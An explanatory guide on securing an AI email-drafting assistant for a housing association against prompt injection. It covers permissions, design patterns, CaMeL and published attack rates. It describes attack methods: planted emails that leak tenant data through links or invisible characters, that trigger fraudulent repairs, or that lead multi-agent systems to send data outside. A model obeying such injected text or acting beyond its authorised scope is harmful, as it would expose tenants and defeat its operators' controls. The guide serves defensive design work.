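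This objection supports giving staff a safe drafting tool, but not letting the tool book repairs. An officer who pastes an email into a personal chatbot discloses that email to another company, but the chatbot cannot open 12,000 tenancy records or send a contractor to someone's home. The agencies' rule is therefore right for the sending and booking version. Banning the drafting version could push staff towards something worse, such as personal chatbots, so a pilot with the most dangerous records removed is the better choice.

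### Which documents bind the association

The agencies' guidance is advice. Its disclaimer describes the contents as general and warns readers not to treat them as legal advice.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, although it often uses "shall", defined as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". An organisation that chooses to follow it must carry out a thorough assessment when deciding whether to create an AI system, and document the business need, the security risks and the planned mitigations. It must also assess the risk of any permissions the system has on other systems, and grant only those the system needs to function. According to the code, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies.

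The government intended the code to become the basis of an international standard, and a 2025 standard from the European standards body ETSI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), repeats the code's requirement for a written assessment. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Endorsement makes it a national standard but not a law, so the association would have to comply only if a contract, a regulator or some other law required it. The association should check whether its agreement with the supplier does.

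Data protection law does bind the association. Article 32 of the UK GDPR, the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires security "appropriate to the risk" and a process for regularly testing it. What is appropriate depends partly on the state of the art and the cost of safeguards. The article does not mention prompt injection or any particular scoring method.

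The association will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, requires one when an organisation combines innovative technology, including AI, with another risk criterion, according to the ICO's *Examples of processing likely to result in high risk*. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* (2018) lists large-scale processing and data about vulnerable people among the criteria, and the tenancy records probably meet both. If the association finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before processing the data, as Data Protection People's *What is a DPIA and when is it required?* explains.

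An OWASP score cannot replace this assessment, because a "high" OWASP rating is not the same as "high risk" in law. OWASP's business impact measures damage to the organisation, while in law the risk is to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data the organisation holds. A leak that does the association almost no damage may still be a high risk to the tenant.

The rules for agents are still developing. The ICO published its early thinking in January 2026, but Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is expressly not guidance. The ICO was also developing a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making at the time, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026). Organisations are still responsible for the data protection compliance of any agents they deploy,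 as SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* explains.

The voluntary documents may still matter after a breach. When the ICO decides on fines, it considers what security measures the organisation had in place, according to the business guide *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*. Digital Watch's *ICO warns organisations about growing AI cyber threats* reports that the ICO has also publicly named indirect prompt injection as a threat. An association that had ignored both the code and the warning would find it harder to argue that its security was appropriate.

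### The decision record

The risk owner should sign a single page before the pilot connects to real data. The owner needs enough authority to refuse the pilot, and should not be the project manager, who wants it to go ahead. For the housing association, the director of housing would be a reasonable choice.

The record should state, in words a tenant would understand, what risk the owner is accepting. Removing the records of tenants known to be at risk greatly reduces the danger, but the association will not know about everyone who is hiding from someone. The director has to accept the remaining risk explicitly or refuse the pilot.

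The approval should also lapse when the system changes. The UK code calls for a fresh look at security risks whenever someone adds or updates a setting, and a new mailbox or a new model could invalidate the original reasoning. A completed record might look like this:

| Entry | Housing association's decision |
|---|---|
| Task and need | Draft replies to about 300 tenant emails a day, for 40 staff |
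| Simpler options | Online form for routine repairs: adopt. Reply templates: keep, but they do not suit complaints |
| Approved | Looking up tenancy records and drafting replies |
| Refused | Sending replies; booking repairs |
| Worst outcome | A violent former partner learns where a tenant lives |
| Severity | Critical as first designed; high under the conditions below (likelihood 6.5, impact 4.0) |
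| Least certain judgements | How many outsiders would try; how often officers would miss a bad draft |
| Conditions | No access to records of tenants known to be at risk; no images or links in drafts; an officer checks and sends every reply |
| Residual risk accepted | An attacker could still obtain a tenant's details, including those of someone in danger whom the association does not know about |
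| Data protection | Date of the DPIA; its conclusion on the risk to tenants; the ICO's response, if the association had to consult it |
| Who can stop the pilot | A named manager and a deputy, without needing further approval |
| Approval ends | At the end of the pilot, or earlier if the model, data sources, permissions or actions change |
| Risk owner | Director of housing: name, signature and date |

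## Limiting what the application can read and do

The director's approval bars the assistant from the records of tenants known to be at risk and from putting images or links in its drafts. It is safer to remove those records from the assistant's account, and to delete links with ordinary code that works the same way whatever an incoming email contains, than to add these conditions to the system prompt. If the supplier relied on the system prompt, the model would have to enforce the conditions while reading an attacker's email in the same prompt.

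David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the application can read and do, which he calls deterministic because they do not depend on an LLM. They still limit the system after an attacker has fooled the model, which a filter cannot do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

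OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The £250 limit on repairs would therefore go in the repairs system. An injection could override a limit written in the prompt, and a limit in the assistant's software would not cover other routes into the repairs system.

Ordinary code protects only against problems its developers thought to check for. In the attack on Instagram accounts, no code checked that the new email address belonged to the account's owner.

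### Three design rules

The simplest rule is that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C recommends this rule, which came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An organisation would not let an outsider use its internal tools, so it should not give those tools to a model that is reading that outsider's email.

While reading a tenant's email, the housing assistant could therefore see only what that tenant is entitled to see, such as their own rent balance and repairs, and not a neighbour's record or the officers' private notes. If the sender were unknown, it could see only public information, such as the repairs policy. The rule reduces the number of records the assistant can open from 12,000 to one or none.

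It can be hard to tell who wrote the text. Attackers can forge a sender's address, and a single email may include forwarded messages from several people. When an email has several authors, the application's privileges should drop to those of the least trusted one. The association can reduce the harm from forged emails by sending each reply to the address already on the tenancy record. This would not protect a tenant whose former partner can read their mailbox or is still named on a joint tenancy.

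Willison's own rule concerns data theft. An attacker can steal data by injection only if the application has all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The housing assistant would have all three if it could send replies. But the rule does not cover a fraudulent lock change, which an attacker can cause without any data leaving the association.

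Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers such actions too. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

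The housing association cannot give up A, because the assistant has to read tenants' emails to answer them. Without B, it could write only general replies. The association therefore has to drop C, so the assistant may not send replies or book repairs by itself. Meta suggests a similar arrangement for a hypothetical email assistant, which may send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

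The rule could fail in two ways. If the association did not count the repairs system as sensitive, an assistant that read emails and booked repairs without access to tenancy records would appear to comply, but could still order a lock change. The rule also applies to each session separately, and a session ends when the application restarts with an empty prompt. If an officer has pasted an injection into a tenancy record, it remains there after the restart, so a later session that reads the record has property A even if it reads no emails.

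### What can still leak through a draft

The officer's approval covers only sending a reply. OpenAI points out that, for a similar customer-service agent, approval does not undo the agent's access to a sensitive record or block other ways the record's contents could leak.

A link is one such route. An injected instruction could make the assistant write a web address with a tenant's phone number encoded in it. If the officer clicks the link to check it, the browser sends the number to the attacker's website before anyone has sent the reply. The association's software should delete every web address from a draft except those on a short list of its own pages. Switching off formatted links is not enough, because many email programs turn typed web addresses into links.

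Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an injection could encode sensitive information in characters that do not appear on the screen, so even a careful reader might miss it. Software can remove these characters by keeping only punctuation, digits and the letters of the languages that tenants use.

A draft may also contain false information. An injection in a tenancy record could make the reply tell a genuine tenant to pay rent into a fraudster's account, and a filter for private data would miss it because the reply would contain none. The association can have its software insert bank details and phone numbers from a fixed template and reject any draft in which the model has written its own.

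### Controls on data, accounts and tools

Permission-aware retrieval searches only the documents the user is allowed to open, so forbidden text never enters the prompt and the model cannot reveal it. Without it, an application might search all of an organisation's documents through one powerful account and rely on the model to withhold what the user shouldn't see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more access than its user has, and less where possible.

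That maximum allows too much access if the housing association's officers can open every tenancy. The software should also match each email to a tenancy and give the assistant only the fields that the sender may see. It can leave out free text that other people wrote, too. In a case study of a booking assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues let the agent see which times are free but not the descriptions of calendar events, where somebody could have planted an injection. The housing assistant could similarly receive the date of a repair without the contractor's notes.

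The assistant also needs its own identity. If it signs in as the officer, it can do everything the officer can, and the logs will not show which of them acted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys. The tenancy system can then open a record only if the officer is allowed to open it and the assistant is allowed to open it for this task.

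A thief could use a password stored in the assistant's settings for months. With short-lived credentials, a separate service issues a new key for each email, and that key might open one tenancy record for five minutes. OpenAI advises keeping credentials out of the text the model receives, since the model could be tricked into repeating them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that the system should check permission at each request, because an attacker can exploit permission that was granted at start-up but is no longer valid.

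The list of allowed tools should name actions, not whole systems. The drafting assistant needs only two actions, fetching the permitted fields of the matched tenancy and saving a draft. A general database query tool would undo the limits on retrieval, though it would be convenient for the supplier. The organisation also needs to review the list whenever a tool changes. OpenAI warns that an update can let a read-only connector change records, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them.

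Spending caps limit the loss from repeated false bookings. If the association allowed bookings but capped them at ten a day, false repairs could cost at most £2,500 a day, compared with £3 million if one were booked for every tenancy. It should also cap paid use of the model, to limit the cost of a flood of long emails like the one described earlier. However, a cap cannot stop a single fraudulent lock change. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an invoice agent that finds an expiring subscription and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract.

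Sandboxing means running software in an isolated environment where it can reach only the files and services it needs. The drafting assistant has no reason to run commands, so the supplier should remove that ability. The supplier should also open tenants' attachments in a sandbox and delete the sandbox afterwards. The sandbox should not share storage with other jobs, which the agent at Cline did.

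The supplier should also restrict outbound traffic so that the assistant's server can contact only the model, the tenancy system and the mailbox. This would stop the server from sending data directly to an attacker's website, but it would not control the officer's browser. A list of approved destinations is not always enough either, because the data in the EchoLeak demonstration left through a Microsoft service.

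### Where a person must approve

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want the people who design or operate a system to decide which costly or irreversible actions need human approval. The agent should not decide this, because an injected instruction could lead it to classify its next step as harmless.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three tiers of control over what an agent does. The agent may read public or openly shared data after a basic check. Before it changes something within the user's own workspace, the user must confirm if any of the details come from an untrusted source. Irreversible or externally visible actions, such as sending an email or a payment, need stronger approval with a second proof of identity. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and the scheme is only a proposal, but the division is sensible. However, it has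 no obvious tier for reading a confidential tenancy record, which may be dangerous even though it changes nothing.

If the housing association later lets the assistant do more than draft replies, it should also require approval for any repair and any change to a tenant's contact details. Before any lock is changed in response to an email, an officer should call the tenant on the number already on file. The assistant should not be able to change that number.

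The approval screen should show what approving the request will do, for example "Change the front-door lock at 14 Elm Road tomorrow, requested by email". That gives an officer more reason to stop than "Approve repairs request", which contains very little information. With 300 emails a day and 40 staff, each officer would check seven or eight drafts a day on average. That is manageable, though people who approve things routinely tend to stop reading them.

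### Correcting an over-privileged agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners do not correct their hypothetical procurement agent line by line, but their recommendations elsewhere in the guidance supply most of what is needed:

| Set-up in the example | Corrected set-up |
|---|---|
| The agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts | It can read the purchase request and the relevant contract, and prepare a payment |
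| The organisation reviews permissions only at deployment | The system checks permission at every request, and staff audit the permissions regularly |
| Other agents trust whatever the procurement agent produces | Each agent proves its identity, and the payment system checks the amount and supplier against the purchase order |
| A minor tool gives its attacker all of the agent's privileges | The tool has its own identity, receives only the data it needs, and is on a list of approved versions |
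| The agent carries out requests that the requester could not carry out personally | The system also checks the requester's own rights |
| The agent can change contracts and approve payments | A person approves each one, and the system then issues a credential for that action only |
| The logs show only that a trusted agent acted | The logs identify the requester, agent and tool, and the agent cannot edit them |

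An attacker who compromised the minor tool could still give the agent false information, such as a misleading description of a supplier, but would then have to get a payment past both the purchase-order check and a member of the finance staff. The organisation loses some of the convenience that led it to grant the broad access.

### Six design patterns

Permissions limit the damage that a manipulated model can do. A team can also design the application so that untrusted text never reaches the part that chooses actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, describe six design patterns for this. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, so each pattern gives up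 some flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | Use in the housing pilot | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Choose a reply template | Get the wrong template chosen |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside material | Fetch the sender's record, then draft | Alter the wording of the draft |
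| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which another step combines | Sort emails by subject and urgency | Get itself misfiled |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Keep the model that reads emails away from the record search | Alter the wording of the draft |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the task before any untrusted data arrives | Handle unusual requests from officers | Alter the data that the program handles |
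| Context-minimisation | The software removes the original request before the model writes its answer | Turn the email into a query, then answer from the record alone | Cause the wrong query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect most applications to need a combination. The housing assistant does much the same job 300 times a day, so a developer can write the plan once, in ordinary code:

1. The software matches the sender's address to a tenancy.
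2. A model without tools reads the email and picks one or more subjects from a fixed list, such as "rent balance" or "repair date".
3. The software fetches only the fields that belong to those subjects.
4. A model without tools drafts a reply from the email and those fields.
5. The software removes links and hidden characters, and addresses the draft to the email address on the tenancy record.
6. An officer checks the draft and sends it.

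A malicious email can still distort the draft's subjects and wording, but the draft can contain only information from the sender's own tenancy, and it goes to the address the association already holds. The design also doesn't need a model that plans. However, it is less flexible, because the assistant will write a poor draft, or none, when an email raises something outside the list.

### How CaMeL works

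An assistant that takes varied requests from staff cannot follow one fixed plan. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is a well-known attempt to protect such assistants. It extends the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a weakness in the dual LLM pattern that CaMeL addresses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in the meeting notes. The planning model sets three steps: find the address, fetch the document and send it. A second model reads the notes but has no tools, so an injection there cannot add a fourth step. However, the injection can make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the unchanged plan then sends the document to the attacker.

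In CaMeL, a planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program. To extract a value such as an email address from untrusted text, the program calls a second model, which has no tools. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and applies those labels to anything derived from it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy. For example, the policy might allow emails only to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

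The plan therefore protects the choice of actions, and the policies protect the data passed to those actions. Willison sees writing and maintaining the policies as a serious burden. He is still enthusiastic about CaMeL because it was the first defence he had seen that was claimed to provide strong guarantees without relying on more AI.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models with and without CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material contains injections, so that one agent delegates work to several specialised agents. Each agent ran CaMeL separately. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of 949 test scenarios per model in which the attack achieved its aim:

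| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune. The benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and in large-scale tests, adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the target reacts, have had some success against every leading model tested. For the strongest models, the case for CaMeL therefore rests more on its design than on these figures.

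CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before seeing any data, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results.

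Other measurements of task completion with CaMeL differ widely. Tallam and Miller cite a rate of 67% on AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under the rival defence. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to run it, and they were comparing it with their own system. An organisation considering CaMeL should measure how much it reduces completion of the organisation's own tasks.

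The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to run it, and they were comparing it with their own system. An organisation considering CaMeL should measure the loss on its own tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any security policies, and adding them can reduce its usefulness further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models defences of this kind mathematically, includes an example policy that allows an email to be sent only if its subject and body are trusted. A reply to a tenant would not meet that condition, because its wording depends on the tenant's email. The association would have to relax the policy for replies and rely on the officer's check.

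### Criticisms and later improvements

CaMeL's guarantees can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and the third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, which still contained the injected instruction, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the data to both the colleague and the outside address.

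The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It reduced the attack success rate to zero for all five models, and on AssetOpsBench it lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. An organisation whose supplier uses several agents should ask how the agents pass text to one another, because protecting each agent separately is not enough.

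Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, object that CaMeL checks its policies only when each tool is called. A plan might run several steps before the interpreter blocks the last one, leaving work half done. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs, and can enforce rules about order, such as "no booking before an officer has approved it". If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives an example of the failure and tries to repair the plan. The check handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

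CaMeL also assumes that the planning model receives only trusted text. Tallam and Miller point out that a user may unknowingly paste in a malicious prompt, as a housing officer could when copying from a tenant's email. *PACE* (2026) considers systems in which the planner also receives descriptions written by an attacker. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer, and that details such as how long a task takes or how often it repeats a step can reveal private information. For the housing assistant, misleading text in a draft is a more immediate concern than timing.

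*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends this kind of separation to agents that operate a computer, notes that the dual LLM pattern cannot handle a task whose steps are set out in untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant is very unlikely to face such a task, but they have in mind one that takes its instructions from its user. A housing officer may just ask for a reply, leaving the tenant's email to determine what the assistant should look up. With the fixed list of subjects, the email can determine only which of the developer's approved lookups the assistant runs, and an officer can answer anything else without the assistant.

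## Choosing a model and filters from published attack rates

Restricting the assistant's access and tools limits what an attacker gains by fooling the model, while the choice of model and any filters affects how often the attacker can fool it. AI companies publish attack success rates, but these depend heavily on the test. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a rate of 1.0% for its model Claude Fable 5.1 on one test, while on another, attacks succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios.

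### Three partial defences

One defence marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. In Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, the software alters the tenant's email before adding it to the prompt. It can put markers around the email, insert an unusual character between the words, or encode the whole text. The developer instructs the model in the system prompt to read text in this form but not to obey it. An attacker might imitate markers that appear only at the start and end, which is a reason to mark every word. Encoded text stands out most clearly, but a weaker model may misread it.

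Spotlighting is cheap, because a supplier can add it without retraining the model. However, the model can still ignore the marking.

AI companies also train models to rank instructions by their source. In the housing assistant, the supplier's system prompt would rank highest, then the officer's request, then the tenant's email. OpenAI describes direct prompt injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Google trains its Gemini models on examples of attacks, and says this significantly improved Gemini 2.5's defences against indirect injection.

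Ranking works less well for tenants' emails than for web pages, because emails contain many legitimate requests. The assistant should act on "please tell me when the plumber is coming" but not on "please include the phone number of the flat upstairs". Both requests arrive in the lowest-ranked text, so the model has to determine which one fits the officer's purpose.

The third defence is a classifier, a separate program that sorts text or actions into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes classifiers at two points. "Probes" inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction. In a setting called auto mode, another classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. The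 drafting assistant can only fetch permitted fields and save a draft, so a classifier on its actions would have little to block, and a classifier on incoming emails would matter more.

A classifier also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless emails, officers would have about 60 false alarms to review in four working weeks. If only one malicious email arrived in that time, they might well release it along with the harmless ones. The association should therefore ask the supplier both how many attacks a filter catches and how often it flags harmless messages.

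The crudest filter is a blocklist, which rejects messages containing particular phrases. David C warns against relying on one, because an attacker can reword the instruction. He also distrusts products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) supports him, reporting that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences tested. Google says its own defences aim more modestly to push attackers towards methods that are easier to identify or need more resources.

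### What Anthropic measured

The 1.0% rate comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' AI institutes, describe one of these competitions. For the benchmark, Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and selected 1,804 that worked well across different models. These attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attackers' aims include stealing private data, destroying data and triggering unintended payments.

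The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was still vulnerable mainly when operating a computer through its screen, where its rate was 4.1%. Its rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for using tools. Of the three, tool use is the closest to the housing assistant's work.

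These results make new models look somewhat more robust than they are. Attackers in the competitions tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that none of the 1,804 attacks were tailored to Fable 5.1.

Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security", and it reports other tests too. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan had let the coding attacker practise on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, with ten attempts each. The table gives Fable 5.1's results by scenario, with the share of attempts that succeeded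 in brackets:

| Test | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 31 of 40 (9.26%) | 18 of 40 (2.05%) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 38 of 40 (56.87%) | 36 of 40 (12.80%) |
| Operating a computer | 2 of 14 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 (0.07%) |
| Using a browser | 10 of 110 (2.64%) | 0 of 110 (0%), in auto mode |

Most of the coding results for Fable 5.1 come from a different model. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 classifiers for dangerous cyber security and biology requests, and when one of them blocks a request, an older model may answer instead. In the first coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid answers. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself in that test and 2,826 with the stronger attacker, and no attack on those requests succeeded. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier had probably diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Emails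 about dripping taps would rarely trigger that classifier, but the association should still ask the supplier which model answers when an email does trigger it.

According to Anthropic, the coding tests deliberately favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This is partly true of the housing pilot, where a tenant's former partner cannot see the system prompt or a draft that an officer deletes. But if the supplier sells the same assistant to other landlords, an attacker might find a copy that is easier to practise on.

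### How to read a rate

A published attack rate may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. With the stronger coding attacker and the probes switched on, about 13% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 90% of scenarios. The first figure is more useful if the association expects one opportunistic email, and the second if it expects a determined person with time to keep trying. The probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but protected only two more scenarios out of 40.

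The strength of the attacks can matter more than the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, its employee Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was describing the tests available at the time, and a stronger attacker appeared within two months. In September's first coding test, 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded without probes, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

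Attack success rates also depend on the task. VentureBeat compared results for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, every attack failed, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result would therefore badly understate the risk of an assistant that controls a desktop.

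OpenAI's results show a similar gap between direct and indirect injection. TechRepublic reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks, a rate about 75 times as high. The association needs the higher figure because the housing assistant reads strangers' emails. That figure is the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real organisation.

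Differences in safeguards and settings can make two results hard to compare. Anthropic had Claude models tested on Gray Swan's benchmark without their special protection against prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had extra safeguards. In the stronger coding test, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 19.47% to 40.30% when the model could not reason before answering. Gray Swan also found that some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had been reasoning, and corrected the settings. A supplier that switches off reasoning to save time or money should therefore not quote results obtained with it on.

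A model's published attack rate can change because the test changed. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on 28 scenarios. By September the rate was 4.8% on 37 scenarios, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and had begun to include answers from the older models that take over blocked requests. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 became weaker. An organisation should compare models only within the same edition of a benchmark.

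### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A rate for one attempt tells an organisation little about an attacker who sends a hundred emails. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here (1 − *p*) is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail.

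Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show how far this can be from the measured result. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, and the formula predicts the rest as follows:

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 − 0.953^10 = 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.953^100 = 99% | 63% |

The formula's result is too high because attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and an attack that has failed many times in a hard scenario will probably fail again.

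For example, if attacks succeed half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average success rate for a single attempt is 5%. From that average, the formula predicts a 40% chance of success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. But the attacker would almost always succeed within ten attempts in the weak scenario and never in the others, so the actual average is about 10% after ten attempts and stays there however long the attacker continues.

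Anthropic's first coding test shows the same pattern. With a 9.26% success rate per attempt, at least one success in 200 attempts is practically certain according to the formula, but all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. The formula can also underestimate the risk if an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first.

The housing pilot is a single scenario. If it resembles the weak scenario in the example, the former partner might succeed with the second or third email, but if it resembles one of the others, a thousand emails would fail. The association cannot tell which it has from an average published across many scenarios, so it also has to test its own application.

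### FrontierBreach

A newer ranking covers 22 models, including several that Anthropic did not compare. For PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, released in November 2026, the company took realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on those its researchers had found. The attackers' aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

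| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial reason to design a test that every leading model sometimes fails. It advertises that no other known benchmark has successfully attacked Gemini 4 Carbon. It has less obvious reason to favour Google over xAI, the maker of Grok, so the large differences between models are probably more trustworthy than the exact rates. The small differences mean little because the intervals for the two Gemini 4 models overlap, as do those for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

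GPT-5.6 Sol's rate here is almost nine times the 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection. The two figures could both be right, since the tasks and attacks differ. PromptArmor also labels its results "k=5", and a reader should check whether that means five chances for each attack or an average of five runs. Giving each attack five chances would produce higher rates than giving it one.

An organisation also needs to check the ranking for the exact version of a model. Grok improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did markedly worse than Kimi K3, so a higher version number or the word "Pro" is not evidence of better resistance.

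### Choosing for the housing pilot

The association will probably have to accept whichever model its supplier uses or choose another supplier. It can still ask for the model's exact version and the results for indirect injection in tasks that involve tools. It should also ask which of the tested safeguards its own assistant will have. Anthropic runs its probes in many of its own products, but a supplier that connects directly to the model should not assume that they are included. Until the supplier confirms that the assistant will have the probes, the association should use the figures measured without them.

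The association can use these rates to rule out weak models. Several models are at or below 10% on FrontierBreach, so it would need a strong reason to accept one at 50%. The rates are not good enough to choose between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the association can reasonably decide between those two on draft quality, data protection terms and price.

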